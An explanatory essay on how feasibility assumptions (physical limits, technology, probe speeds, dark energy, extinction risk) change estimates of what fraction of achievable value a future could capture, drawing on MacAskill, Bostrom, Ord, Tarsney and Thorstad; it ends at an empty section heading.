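# Feasibility assumptions in estimates of how much value the future could capture

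## What does it mean to say that a future achieves a tenth of what it could?

People who write about the long-term future often describe how well a future would go as a fraction of the value humanity could have achieved. Every such fraction depends on a feasibility assumption, which defines what counts as achievable. That might be everything the laws of physics allow, or only what has a realistic chance of happening. Changing the assumption can enormously change the fraction for the same future.

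Many of these estimates come from longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is one of the most important moral tasks of our time. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) put the timescale at thousands or even millions of years. The philosopher Tarsney notes that the argument for longtermism begins with how big the far future is.

In *Introducing Better Futures*, a recent essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that he thinks that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future "less than 10% as good as the best feasible futures". This forecast isn't necessarily gloomy, because he also says that a future could be truly wonderful compared with today's world and still fall radically short of what is possible. How good a tenth would be depends on how good the best feasible futures are.

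### Scoring a future

Scoring a future takes two fixed points. One is the zero point, and most writers in this area use human extinction. The other is the benchmark, or V* for short, which gets the value 1, or 100%. Every other future gets a score according to how far it lies along the line between them:

score = (value − zero) / (V* − zero)

If extinction is worth 0 units and the benchmark is worth 100, a future worth 10 units scores 10%. A future worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering, gets a negative score. A score can exceed 100% if the benchmark is worse than the best future available.

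Health economists do something similar when they compare medical treatments. They value death at 0, a year in perfect health at 1, and a year with chronic pain or a disability somewhere in between. They also face a similar difficulty, since perfect health is very hard to define.

The score also depends on where zero is set. In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) counts an outcome as extinction only if the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. Even then, aliens might settle our part of the universe. If that left the universe worth 5 units instead of 0, a future worth 10 out of 100 would score (10 − 5) / (100 − 5), or about 5%. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) keeps extinction at zero by counting only the difference that life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. For some comparisons, it also considers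 setting zero at a universe where AI systems with no feelings and a worthless goal have taken over and spread.

### What the numbers mean

The formula is only useful if value is already a quantity, and no instrument measures the value of a civilisation. MacAskill therefore defines the quantity through gambles. A future's score is the probability p at which getting that future for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that leads to the benchmark with probability p and to extinction otherwise. For a middling future, the gamble is better when p is close to 1 and worse when p is close to 0, so the two are equally good at some p in between.

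A future scores 0.5 if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the benchmark and human extinction. A future that achieves a tenth of what it could is as good as a 10% chance of the benchmark and a 90% chance of extinction.

Giving a happy and peaceful future a score of 10% is a much stronger claim than saying "there is a lot of room for improvement". It implies that an 11% chance of the benchmark, with an 89% chance of extinction, would be better than a guarantee of that future. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the view that only a narrow range of futures gets close to the best feasible ones, but they admit that this is not intuitively obvious given this definition of value. If this view is right, they say, we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over a guarantee of any one of many futures that seem truly wonderful.

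The phrase "hope for" is deliberate, because calling a gamble better ranks outcomes without settling what anyone should do. Someone could agree that the gamble is better and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

The method also doesn't work for every moral view. It borrows a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which needs four conditions:

- For any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good (completeness).
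- If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C (transitivity).
- Some probability always balances a gamble between a better and a worse outcome against a guaranteed outcome in the middle (continuity).
- Mixing the same third possibility into two prospects never reverses their order (independence).

Many thoughtful people reject the first condition, completeness. They might say that a future of quiet contemplation and a future of restless exploration are not comparable, in which case there may be no single number for the value of either. Forethought calls completeness "a very substantive assumption" and leaves open how much would change without it. Any claim about fractions of achievable value applies only to moral views that allow such numbers.

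For views that do allow them, equal steps along the scale matter equally, so going from 10% to 20% is worth as much as going from 45% to 55%.

### Averages over many futures

Nobody knows which future will happen, so most headline figures are averages. An expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a surviving civilisation has an even chance of a future worth 5 units or one worth 15, the expected value given survival, or E, is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 15 = 10 units. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the benchmark is worth 100, that is an expected score of 10%.

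Very different situations can produce the same expected score of 10%. Every likely future might achieve about a tenth of the benchmark, or one surviving future in ten might reach it while the rest are worthless. MacAskill's "less than 10%" is an expected score of this kind, so we can't tell from it alone which situation humanity is in.

### Does twice as much mean twice as good?

Scores also depend on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value, so ten planets full of happy people are worth ten times as much as one. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example.

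On a bounded view, total value cannot exceed a finite ceiling, so extra resources add less and less. Suppose the ceiling is 100 units, the first happy planet is worth 50, and each further planet halves the remaining gap. Two planets are worth 75, three 87.5, and ten about 99.9. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a general way to construct such a view, which is to add up everyone's wellbeing and apply a function that always rises but never passes a fixed limit.

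If the ten planets are the benchmark, a single planet scores 10% on the linear view and about 50% on the bounded one. People who hold different views can agree completely about what life on that planet is like and still disagree about how much the other nine would add.

### One future, two scores

Even under a fixed theory of value, a society's score depends on the benchmark. Suppose a society is worth 10 units and extinction is worth 0. If the best achievable future is worth 20 units, the society scores 50%. If the best achievable future is worth 200 units, the same society scores 5%, though nobody in it is poorer or less happy. The society is as good as a 50% chance of the 20-unit future or a 5% chance of the 200-unit future, with extinction otherwise, and both gambles have an expected value of 10 units.

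With extinction at 0, we can convert a score to a new benchmark by multiplying it by the old benchmark and dividing by the new one. Here that gives 50% × 20 / 200 = 5%. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the conversion never changes which of two futures is better, or how many times better. A society worth 5 units goes from 25% to 2.5% and remains half as good as the first. Extinction would still destroy 10 units of value in the first society and 5 in the second. However, the apparent shortfall grows, from 50% to 95% for the first society.

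Astronomers have already moved a benchmark in this way. Forethought notes that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe, the region that something sent from Earth could ever reach, is over a billion times larger than people had thought. For anyone who holds a linear view and measures futures against full use of that region, the discovery cut the score of any future confined to the solar system by a factor of more than a billion, without making those futures any worse.

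### What can set the benchmark

Four different things can decide what counts as achievable.

Physical limits give the most generous benchmark. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how far a civilisation could ever travel or send a signal, given the speed of light and the expansion of space, and treats these distances as bounds on what it could achieve. The benchmark is then the best outcome anyone could produce with everything inside those bounds, however unlikely that outcome is.

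A future might break no law of physics and still have almost no chance of happening, so MacAskill sets the benchmark at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

A benchmark can also depend on which institutions seem feasible. Governments, markets and treaties have to keep turning resources into good lives for a very long time. Someone who doubts that any institutions could run a civilisation across many galaxies might count only the value that plausible institutions could deliver.

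The last candidate is idealised reflection, which means thinking about values with full information, ample time and no errors of reasoning. The benchmark is then the future that people would choose after such reflection. MacAskill uses a related idea to avoid taking sides on whether moral truth exists. He lets readers who doubt that there is a "correct" moral view substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal reflective process. Reflection can change which future is best, whereas the other three candidates, physics, probability and institutions, limit which futures are considered.

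### Three futures to compare

Three futures of very different sizes make useful test cases.

In **common-sense utopia**, a future described by Moorhouse and MacAskill, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many different groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war. Science continues to advance without endangering the world, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little. The description gives the number of people alive at once but no end date. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this future as confined to the solar system when they compare it with larger ones.

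Many people would say that common-sense utopia is close to as good as things can get. Forethought tests this intuition by asking whether any future is so good that a gamble with a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction would be better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Forethought reports having the common-sense intuition that no future is that good. Anyone who agrees and accepts the gamble definition of value is committed to giving common-sense utopia a score of at least 0.1% against every possible benchmark. A bounded view can be compatible with that minimum, but a linear view can't, because a large enough benchmark will push the score of any fixed future below it.

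**A flourishing Milky Way** is an ideal society that has spread across our whole galaxy but no further. It is far larger than common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that filling a galaxy with good lives might produce billions of times as much value as staying in the solar system. They also point out that people in the smaller future might never notice anything missing, since a larger population wouldn't necessarily make any of them better off.

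**Full use of the affectable universe** is the largest of the three. Ord estimates that this region contains about 20 billion galaxies. Full use means putting almost all of their matter and energy to whatever use produces the most value. A civilisation could settle every galaxy and still fall short of this, by using them badly or only quite well. Nobody knows what the most valuable use would be. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might involve something the size of a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

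## How much would physics allow, and which technology is assumed?

The laws of physics limit how much matter a civilisation could reach. The value it could get from that matter depends on its engines, its computers and whether people can live as software. Anyone who estimates the physical limit on value therefore has to assume some level of technology, and that assumption can affect the estimate more than the physics does.

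### Three estimates for the same stars

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known estimate in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He asked how many potential lives humanity loses for each century it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. The energy that stars now radiate into empty space could have supported those lives.

Bostrom takes the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion. He estimates that one star could run a planet-sized computer performing 10⁴² operations per second. Building it would take advanced molecular nanotechnology, which means machinery made with atomic precision. He puts the processing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second, and thinks that simulating a person's surroundings wouldn't add much. The rest is arithmetic:

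10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once

If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second.

This estimate assumes that simulated people have experiences and that their lives matter morally. Bostrom also gives a figure for biological people alone. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ of them, 10²³ could live in the supercluster at once, and a century of delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives.

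Both figures are far below an earlier estimate of at least 10⁴⁶ lives per century. That estimate is based on the rate at which entropy is rising, roughly the rate at which the universe's energy is becoming too evenly spread to use. It assumes a civilisation could have used all of that energy to support lives. Bostrom rejects it because no known technology could come close to doing this.

The three figures differ because each uses a different test of feasibility. The last column below shows how the choice of test affects the assessment of common-sense utopia, with its hundred billion people, on a linear view that counts every life equally.

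| What counts as feasible | Lives per century | Score of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of energy that thermodynamics permits | 10⁴⁶ | 10⁻³⁵ |
| Machines that engineers have at least outlined | 10³⁸ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Biological people living around stars | 10²³ | 10⁻¹² |

Bostrom reasonably left out speculative technology because he wanted a lower bound on the loss. But someone choosing a benchmark will set it too low if they leave out a technology that later turns out to work. Bostrom's objection to the 10⁴⁶ figure is a good reason not to use it as a lower bound, but it doesn't show that the physical limit is lower.

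### Technological maturity

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom later named the level of technology he had in mind "technological maturity". A civilisation reaches it when its productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. This definition avoids the need to list future inventions, but people who disagree about what is feasible can use the term for civilisations with very different powers.

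In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom extends the calculation to the whole cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter, energy and space that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. He estimates that this includes between about 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars, depending on how fast its probes can travel. For biological people, he supposes that one star in ten has a habitable planet, and that each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years. With lives of a century, the higher star count gives:

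10²⁰ × 0.1 × 10⁹ × 10⁷ = 10³⁵ lives

For digital people, he estimates that the same stars could power at least 10⁸⁵ operations before they burn out. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, simulating a century of one person's life takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the stars could power more than 10⁵⁸ such lives.

Including digital minds multiplied Bostrom's total by 10¹⁵ in 2003 and by 10²³ in 2014. Most of the increase comes from his assumption in 2014 that computers could perform 10⁴⁷ operations per second for each star, up from 10⁴². His 2014 estimate also assumes fewer biological people per star and counts them over a shorter period than the computers.

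### How far could probes travel?

Stars count toward the endowment only if something from Earth can reach them. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is the most detailed engineering study. It uses a test called exploratory engineering, which allows a technology if it is compatible with known physics and future scientists could plausibly build it. In applying the test, the paper assumes that humans will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform. Self-replicating machines pass easily, because an acorn is already a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making more acorns.

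The proposed probe carries a 30-gram payload that would land on an asteroid or planet and copy itself. The launch energy would come from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, built by taking Mercury apart. Sending probes to every galaxy within reach would take no more than six hours of the Sun's output. Even if the payload had to weigh 500 tons, the job would take at most about 11,400 years.

Stopping is harder, because each probe has to carry its own fuel for braking. A fusion-powered probe needs to weigh about 14 tons at launch to bring the 30 grams to rest from 80% of the speed of light. From 99%, it would need to weigh more than a billion tons. The type of engine therefore limits how fast the probes can travel, and so how many galaxies they can get to before the expansion of space puts the rest out of reach.

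| Braking engine | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached by coasting | Galaxies reached at a sustained speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 116 million | 2.5 billion |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 762 million | 10 billion |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 19 billion |

The coasting figures are from Armstrong and Sandberg. The last column follows from a rule in Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* for craft that keep returning to full speed, for example by breaking the journey into shorter trips. Such a craft travelling at half the speed of light can get half as far as light can, so it can reach an eighth of the volume, or 2.5 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. A coasting probe gradually loses speed as space expands, which can reduce its range by up to half. The columns also use different galaxy counts. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, while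 Ord uses a newer estimate that has more than twice as many in the same volume.

At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation could reach only a thousandth of the matter that light can reach. Below about 0.2% of light speed, it might never escape the Milky Way's gravity. If it couldn't escape, a flourishing Milky Way would be the best future that physics allows, and would score 100% instead of less than a billionth.

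### Which matter and energy could it use?

A civilisation that reaches a galaxy might still be unable to use most of it. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) lists the matter within range of probes launched at 99% of light speed. Planets, asteroids and other condensed matter come to about 2.7 × 10⁴⁷ kilograms. Stars have about 700 times that mass, and the total, including gas and dark matter, is 85,000 times that mass. Sandberg and colleagues regard planets and asteroids as known to be useful and stars as plausibly useful, but they are less sure about the rest. Ord notes that 98% of all matter is dark matter or very thin gas between galaxies, and that it may be impossible to use either.

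Estimates of how much energy is available also depend on the technology assumed. Over its whole life, a star turns less than 0.1% of its mass into light. Letting matter spiral into a black hole would release 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilisation that could capture this light would get at least 57 times as much energy from the same star.

The assumed technology also affects how bad the waste Bostrom describes looks. If a civilisation can only use starlight, it permanently loses part of its endowment every year that starlight goes unused. If it can turn a reasonable fraction of ordinary matter into energy, the starlight it misses before arriving hardly matters. Better technology raises the benchmark, so the starlight lost through delay can be a smaller share of it.

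### What does delay cost?

Delay also puts galaxies permanently out of reach. The affectable universe currently has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains less than 5% of the galaxies we can see. Ord calculates that about three galaxies leave it every year. Ord (2020) argues in *The precipice* that we should look at the relative loss when deciding whether to hurry, and this is only about one part in five billion per year.

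| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

After about 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would be left. These percentages are nearly the same for any speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light, so accepting them doesn't require knowing which engines will work.

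On these figures, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves what the civilisation achieves in each galaxy, or raises the chance of getting that far, by one part in five billion. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion in *Astronomical Waste*, calculating that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Whether the future people are biological or digital makes little difference here, because it changes the value lost to delay and the value lost to extinction by roughly the same factor.

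### Is there a ceiling at all?

If achievable value were infinite, any future of finite value would capture 0% of it. In *What is the upper limit of value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that achievable value is finite unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways.

The accelerating expansion of space limits how much matter anyone can reach, and the eventual decay of matter limits how long anyone can use it. A finite region with finite energy can store only a finite amount of information. One estimate puts this at about 8 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe. The region can therefore be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. If we rank those states from worst to best, the best is a finite number of steps above the worst.

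Someone could reply that one of the steps is infinitely large. Suppose a person thinks that a single banana is better than any number of blueberries. Sandberg and Manheim answer that only some finite number of blueberries, M, could ever exist. If a blueberry is worth 1 unit and a banana M + 1, the banana always wins, and no infinite values are needed. (For a third good that always beats the other two, they suggest a value of M² + 1. That is too small, since if M is 2, two bananas are worth 6 units and the top good only 5. A value of (M + 1)² works.)

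Gambles are a harder case, and the definition of a score depends on them. The banana lover might prefer the tiniest chance of a banana to a guaranteed heap of blueberries, and a value of M + 1 can't explain that. Sandberg and Manheim respond that some probabilities are too small to matter. They imagine Robert, who gives up a guaranteed dollar for a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of $100 billion. If the money appeared in his account, he should still think a mistake or a forgery was far more likely than a win. They find it absurd for him to choose an outcome that he could never be convinced had happened, whatever the evidence. This is probably the weakest step in the argument, because the money could be good for Robert even if he never believed he had won it.

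Sandberg and Manheim also accept that current physics might be wrong. Even a small probability that nature allows infinite value would make expected value infinite. They reply that the usual arguments for maximising expected value rely on risks that recur or that people can hedge, and that uncertainty about which physical laws our universe has is neither kind of risk.

The same physical limits restrict economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size after 100,000 years. Light takes about that long to cross the Milky Way, so all of this growth would have to happen within roughly one galaxy. Sandberg and Manheim suppose that people instantly turned the galaxy's entire mass into 4 × 10⁴⁰ human beings, each producing as much every year as the whole world does today. The economy would still have grown by an average of only about 0.1% a year.

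In the longer run, a civilisation expanding at the speed of light gains resources in proportion to the cube of the time elapsed. Growth at any steady percentage rate would eventually outpace those resources, so growth has to slow down. This applies most clearly to value that depends on the amount of matter and energy. In an appendix, Sandberg and Manheim allow that value could grow exponentially for a while if it depended instead on the number of states that matter can store. It would still reach a limit, but a vastly higher one.

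### Would it pay to wait for a colder universe?

Physicists and philosophers also disagree about how much computation a given amount of energy could support. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant, so halving the temperature halves this minimum. The coldest thing widely available will eventually be the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as space expands.

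Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the temperature of the universe will level off at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. A unit of energy could then erase around 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. If this is right, a civilization would gain more computation by waiting than by expanding. The mass of the Earth, converted to energy in that cold era, would power more computation than the entire observable universe could now. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that this might be why we see no aliens, who could be dormant until the universe cools.

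If value is proportional to computation, the gain would greatly change the benchmark. A civilisation that filled the affectable universe and spent all its energy today would capture only 10⁻³⁰ as much value as one that waited.

Sandberg and colleagues don't expect anyone to get the full gain. They estimate that a computer running on the ordinary matter of a supercluster could perform 10¹¹⁵ erasures near the lowest temperature, but it would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each one. They describe a computer at 10⁻⁸ degrees as more realistic, because below that temperature quantum effects cause most of the errors and further cooling stops helping. That computer would perform 10⁹³ erasures, so the upper limit in their paper varies by a factor of 10²² depending on which computer they assume.

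Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. Erasing a bit moves its disorder somewhere else, and they point out that Sandberg and colleagues assume all of it has to go into the background radiation. Today's universe has plenty of other places to put it. For example, a civilisation could run an engine between a hot object and a cold one, use the power to erase bits, and push the disorder into the cold object. It could continue until the two objects reached the same temperature.

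The number of bits it could erase this way depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start. Physicists call this distance negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error whatever the temperature of the sky. On this account, waiting gains a civilisation nothing until it controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every temperature difference within it.

Bennett and colleagues make the stronger case about what to do now, since the present universe is clearly full of hot and cold objects. Their reply does less to lower the limit on total computation. In their own model, a civilisation that has used up everything else can still get more computation by waiting for the background to cool, and the gain is roughly inversely proportional to the temperature. They doubt that this would hold in a more realistic model, because it is difficult to insulate anything for that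 long. Ord treats the gain as an upper bound, because hardware might never work reliably at such low temperatures.

### What if dark energy is changing?

The size of the affectable universe depends on dark energy, the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion of space accelerate. Cosmologists describe it by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. The standard model sets w at exactly −1 for all time, and all the distances above depend on this assumption.

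The furthest distance that a signal sent today could ever cover, measured on today's map of the galaxies, is

c × ∫ dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of space at time t compared with today. If w stays fixed above −1, a(t) eventually grows like t raised to the power 2 / (3(1 + w)). The integral is finite only when that power is greater than 1, which means that w must be below −1/3.

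There is now some evidence that w changes, although Sandberg and Manheim wrote in 2021 that there was none either for or against it. In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported that its data fit better with dark energy that has been weakening than with dark energy that stays constant. When the team added other observations, including supernovae, the preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova data, which is below the 5 that physicists usually want before they call something a discovery.

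Even if the result holds up, it describes the past, and the reachable region depends on how dark energy behaves in the future. If w settles between −1 and −1/3, the expansion of space will keep accelerating but less strongly, and the affectable universe would be larger than Ord's figure, though still finite. If w fell below −1 and stayed there, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. A civilisation might then have much less time than these estimates assume, and the benchmark would fall.

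If w rose above −1/3 permanently, a civilisation could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. Ord suspects that its resources would still be finite, because most matter would probably have decayed before anyone arrived and rival civilisations might have claimed the rest. But he leaves open the possibility that it could perform infinite computation and last forever by using a fixed supply of energy ever more slowly as space cools. Sandberg and Manheim think that for settlement to continue forever, dark energy would have to change and physicists would also have to be wrong about proton decay and every other process they expect to break down matter in the distant future.

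## How much remains without space settlement, lasting safety or an empty universe?

A civilisation can use the resources of the affectable universe only if it leaves Earth, survives long enough to spread, and finds other galaxies unoccupied. The physical ceilings assume all three conditions. Dropping any one of them can remove most of the lives from the largest estimates.

### If nobody leaves Earth

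Bostrom calculated how many people could exist, while Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated how many we should expect, depending on how far humanity spreads. Each of Newberry's estimates multiplies how long humanity lasts by how many people live per century.

Newberry assumes that a humanity that stays on Earth would survive another million years, based on how rarely natural disasters wipe out species like ours. He also assumes a steady population of 11 billion, which the United Nations expects by 2100. That gives about 10¹⁴ lives, a thousand times as many as there have been so far.

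Newberry assumes that energy limits the population of the Solar System. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches Earth, so he allows two billion times as many people, for an average of 2.5 billion years. For the Milky Way, he multiplies by the number of stars and assumes humanity lasts for trillions of years. The largest case adds billions of galaxies. For digital people, he assumes that 1% of the available starlight powers minds that use 20 watts each, about as much as a human brain.

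| How far humanity spreads | Biological lives per century | Total biological lives | Total digital lives | Score of common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ | 1,000% |
| Solar System | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Affectable universe | 10³⁵ | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ | 10⁻²⁴ |

(Newberry's text and summary table differ by a factor of ten for the two largest cases. These are the summary table's figures.)

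The last column compares common-sense utopia's hundred billion people with each row's biological population over the same length of time, on a linear view. Common-sense utopia scores far more than 100% against Newberry's cautious figure for Earth, but a hundred-millionth if people can settle the Solar System.

Even if humanity probably won't settle space, the expected number of lives can be far higher than the figure in the first row. A one-in-a-million chance of filling the Solar System adds 10²¹ expected lives, ten million times the total for Earth. The chance would have to be as low as one in ten trillion to add no more lives than Earth does.

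Newberry tests this with an extremely sceptical reader who gives settlement of the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and rules out going further. He reports 10²⁸ expected lives for this reader. That must be a mistake, because even if people were certain to fill the Solar System, there would be only 10²⁷ biological lives, and the reader expects almost no digital ones. The listed inputs give about 10²³, still a billion times the figure for Earth.

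Greaves and MacAskill rely on Newberry's estimates in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. According to Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), they use 10¹⁴ lives for Earth, 10²⁷ for the Solar System and 10³⁶ for the Milky Way.

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley may not need the larger figures for their argument. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), they also arrive at 10¹⁴ lives, by giving humanity a 0.1% chance of surviving on Earth for a billion years with ten billion people per century. On that estimate, a $20 billion asteroid-deflection system that cut the chance of extinction this century by one in two million would save 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each, even if nobody ever left Earth.

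### Does spreading out change the answer?

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) compares spending $1 million on public health programmes that give people 10,000 extra years of healthy life with spending it to slightly raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years.

Tarsney estimates this small increase by supposing that humanity could raise the chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for those thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which he calls p.

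What that tiny increase is worth depends on what survivors go on to do. Tarsney has one model for a civilisation that stays on Earth and another for one that expands:

Earth-bound: p × ∫ vₑ e^(−rt) dt

Expanding: p × ∫ (vₑ + vₛ n(t)) e^(−rt) dt

Here vₑ is the value produced on Earth each year, vₛ is the value produced around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by time t. r is the rate of events that would cancel the benefit of having survived. A later catastrophe might destroy the survivors, or, if humanity had died out, another civilisation might have taken its place. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that no such event has happened by time t.

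Tarsney chooses mostly cautious values, assuming that Earth produces what it does today, each settled star supports only 300 million people, and settlers move outwards at a tenth of the speed of light. The next table gives the value of the money spent on survival as a multiple of the health programmes' value.

| Cancelling events per year (r) | Earth-bound | Expanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
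| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |

In the first row, settlement adds almost nothing, because the civilisation rarely lasts long enough to settle anywhere beyond Earth. In the last row, it multiplies the value by about four billion. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, and the integral of t³e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴, where r is the extinction rate. When expansion dominates the total, cutting that rate tenfold can therefore make the future 10,000 times more valuable, compared with ten times for an Earth-bound civilisation.

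For an expanding civilisation, spending on survival is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 per year. For an Earth-bound one, r has to be below 0.000000012 per year, which is extremely demanding. Tarsney notes that the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth might alone exceed that limit.

These thresholds depend heavily on his cautious inputs. If $1 million raised the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and the Solar System eventually held 100 times as much value as it does today, an Earth-bound civilisation would only need r to be below about 0.006. That civilisation's future output is very uncertain. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) finds that waste heat could limit growth on Earth within a few hundred years or never, depending on which plausible inputs are used.

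The threshold also depends on the speed of expansion. Thorstad thinks settlers would stay on a new planet until it became crowded. If that takes a thousand years and the next star is five light years away, they spread at 0.5% of the speed of light, and the threshold for an expanding civilisation falls to 0.0000145.

Tarsney doesn't think we should pick one row or one model. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity expands and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is no more than one in a million. With his other cautious inputs, spending on survival is then 47 times better than the health programmes. But nearly all of that advantage comes from a scenario with a one-in-a-million probability, and even in that scenario the money has only a tiny chance of making any difference. Tarsney worries that the case for longtermism might rest on such small chances, and he leaves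 open whether they should guide anyone's choices.

### What if the danger never fades?

Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of extinction in every century, for ever. It has a 90% chance of getting through one century, 81% for two and 35% for ten. The expected number of completed centuries is

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

Humanity could expect to last ten more centuries, counting the one in which it goes extinct. At ten billion people per century, that is about 10¹¹ more lives, roughly as many as there have been so far.

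Thorstad uses the same calculation to revise the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use. The 10% column below applies his method to this example.

| How far humanity spreads | Original estimate | 20% risk per century | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹² | 10¹³ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 10²¹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ |

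Even these figures are too high, because they are based on people filling each region from the start. At a tenth of the speed of light, settling the galaxy would take about a million years. With a 10% risk per century, the chance of surviving that long is less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁷.

The 10% risk shrinks the expected future but doesn't lower a benchmark based on physical limits, because no law of physics fixes the risk at that level. If the benchmark is 10³⁶ lives in the Milky Way, a civilisation that filled the galaxy immediately but faced this risk would have an expected score of about 10⁻¹⁰ on a linear view.

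Constant risk also raises the cost of saving a life. If the expected future were ten centuries long instead of 10,000, the asteroid system in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* would save 50,000 lives instead of 50 million, at a cost of $400,000 per life instead of $400.

Thorstad criticises Bostrom for a related reason. Bostrom argued in 2013 that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, because Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ lives over the next billion years. Thorstad objects that this treats the risk as if humanity faced it only once, when humanity would have to survive ten million centuries. For even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, it would have to reduce the risk to about two in a million per century.

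In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad concludes that removing all extinction risk from this century, but not from later ones, adds one century to the expected future, whatever the risk per century. The expected number of completed centuries rises from nine to ten at 10% risk per century, from four to five at 20%, and from 99 to 100 at 1%. In this model, a higher risk doesn't make preventing extinction more valuable, as many people assume it would, because it also means there is less future to save.

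Growth raises the estimates, but not enough to restore the original figures. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, then at 10% risk per century the future is worth 90 times the first century, compared with nine times without growth. If value grows with the square instead, so that the second century is worth four times as much as the first and the third nine times as much, the future is worth 1,710 times the first century.

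All of these estimates also assume that people will fill the space available. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at about 1.66 children per woman. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. The projection makes a big leap by extending a fairly recent trend for ever, and people could always decide to have more children. Because they could, low birth rates reduce what we should expect of the future but not what humanity could achieve. Thorstad points out that digital populations designed to value expansion might come much closer to the maximum.

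### Could humanity reach safety?

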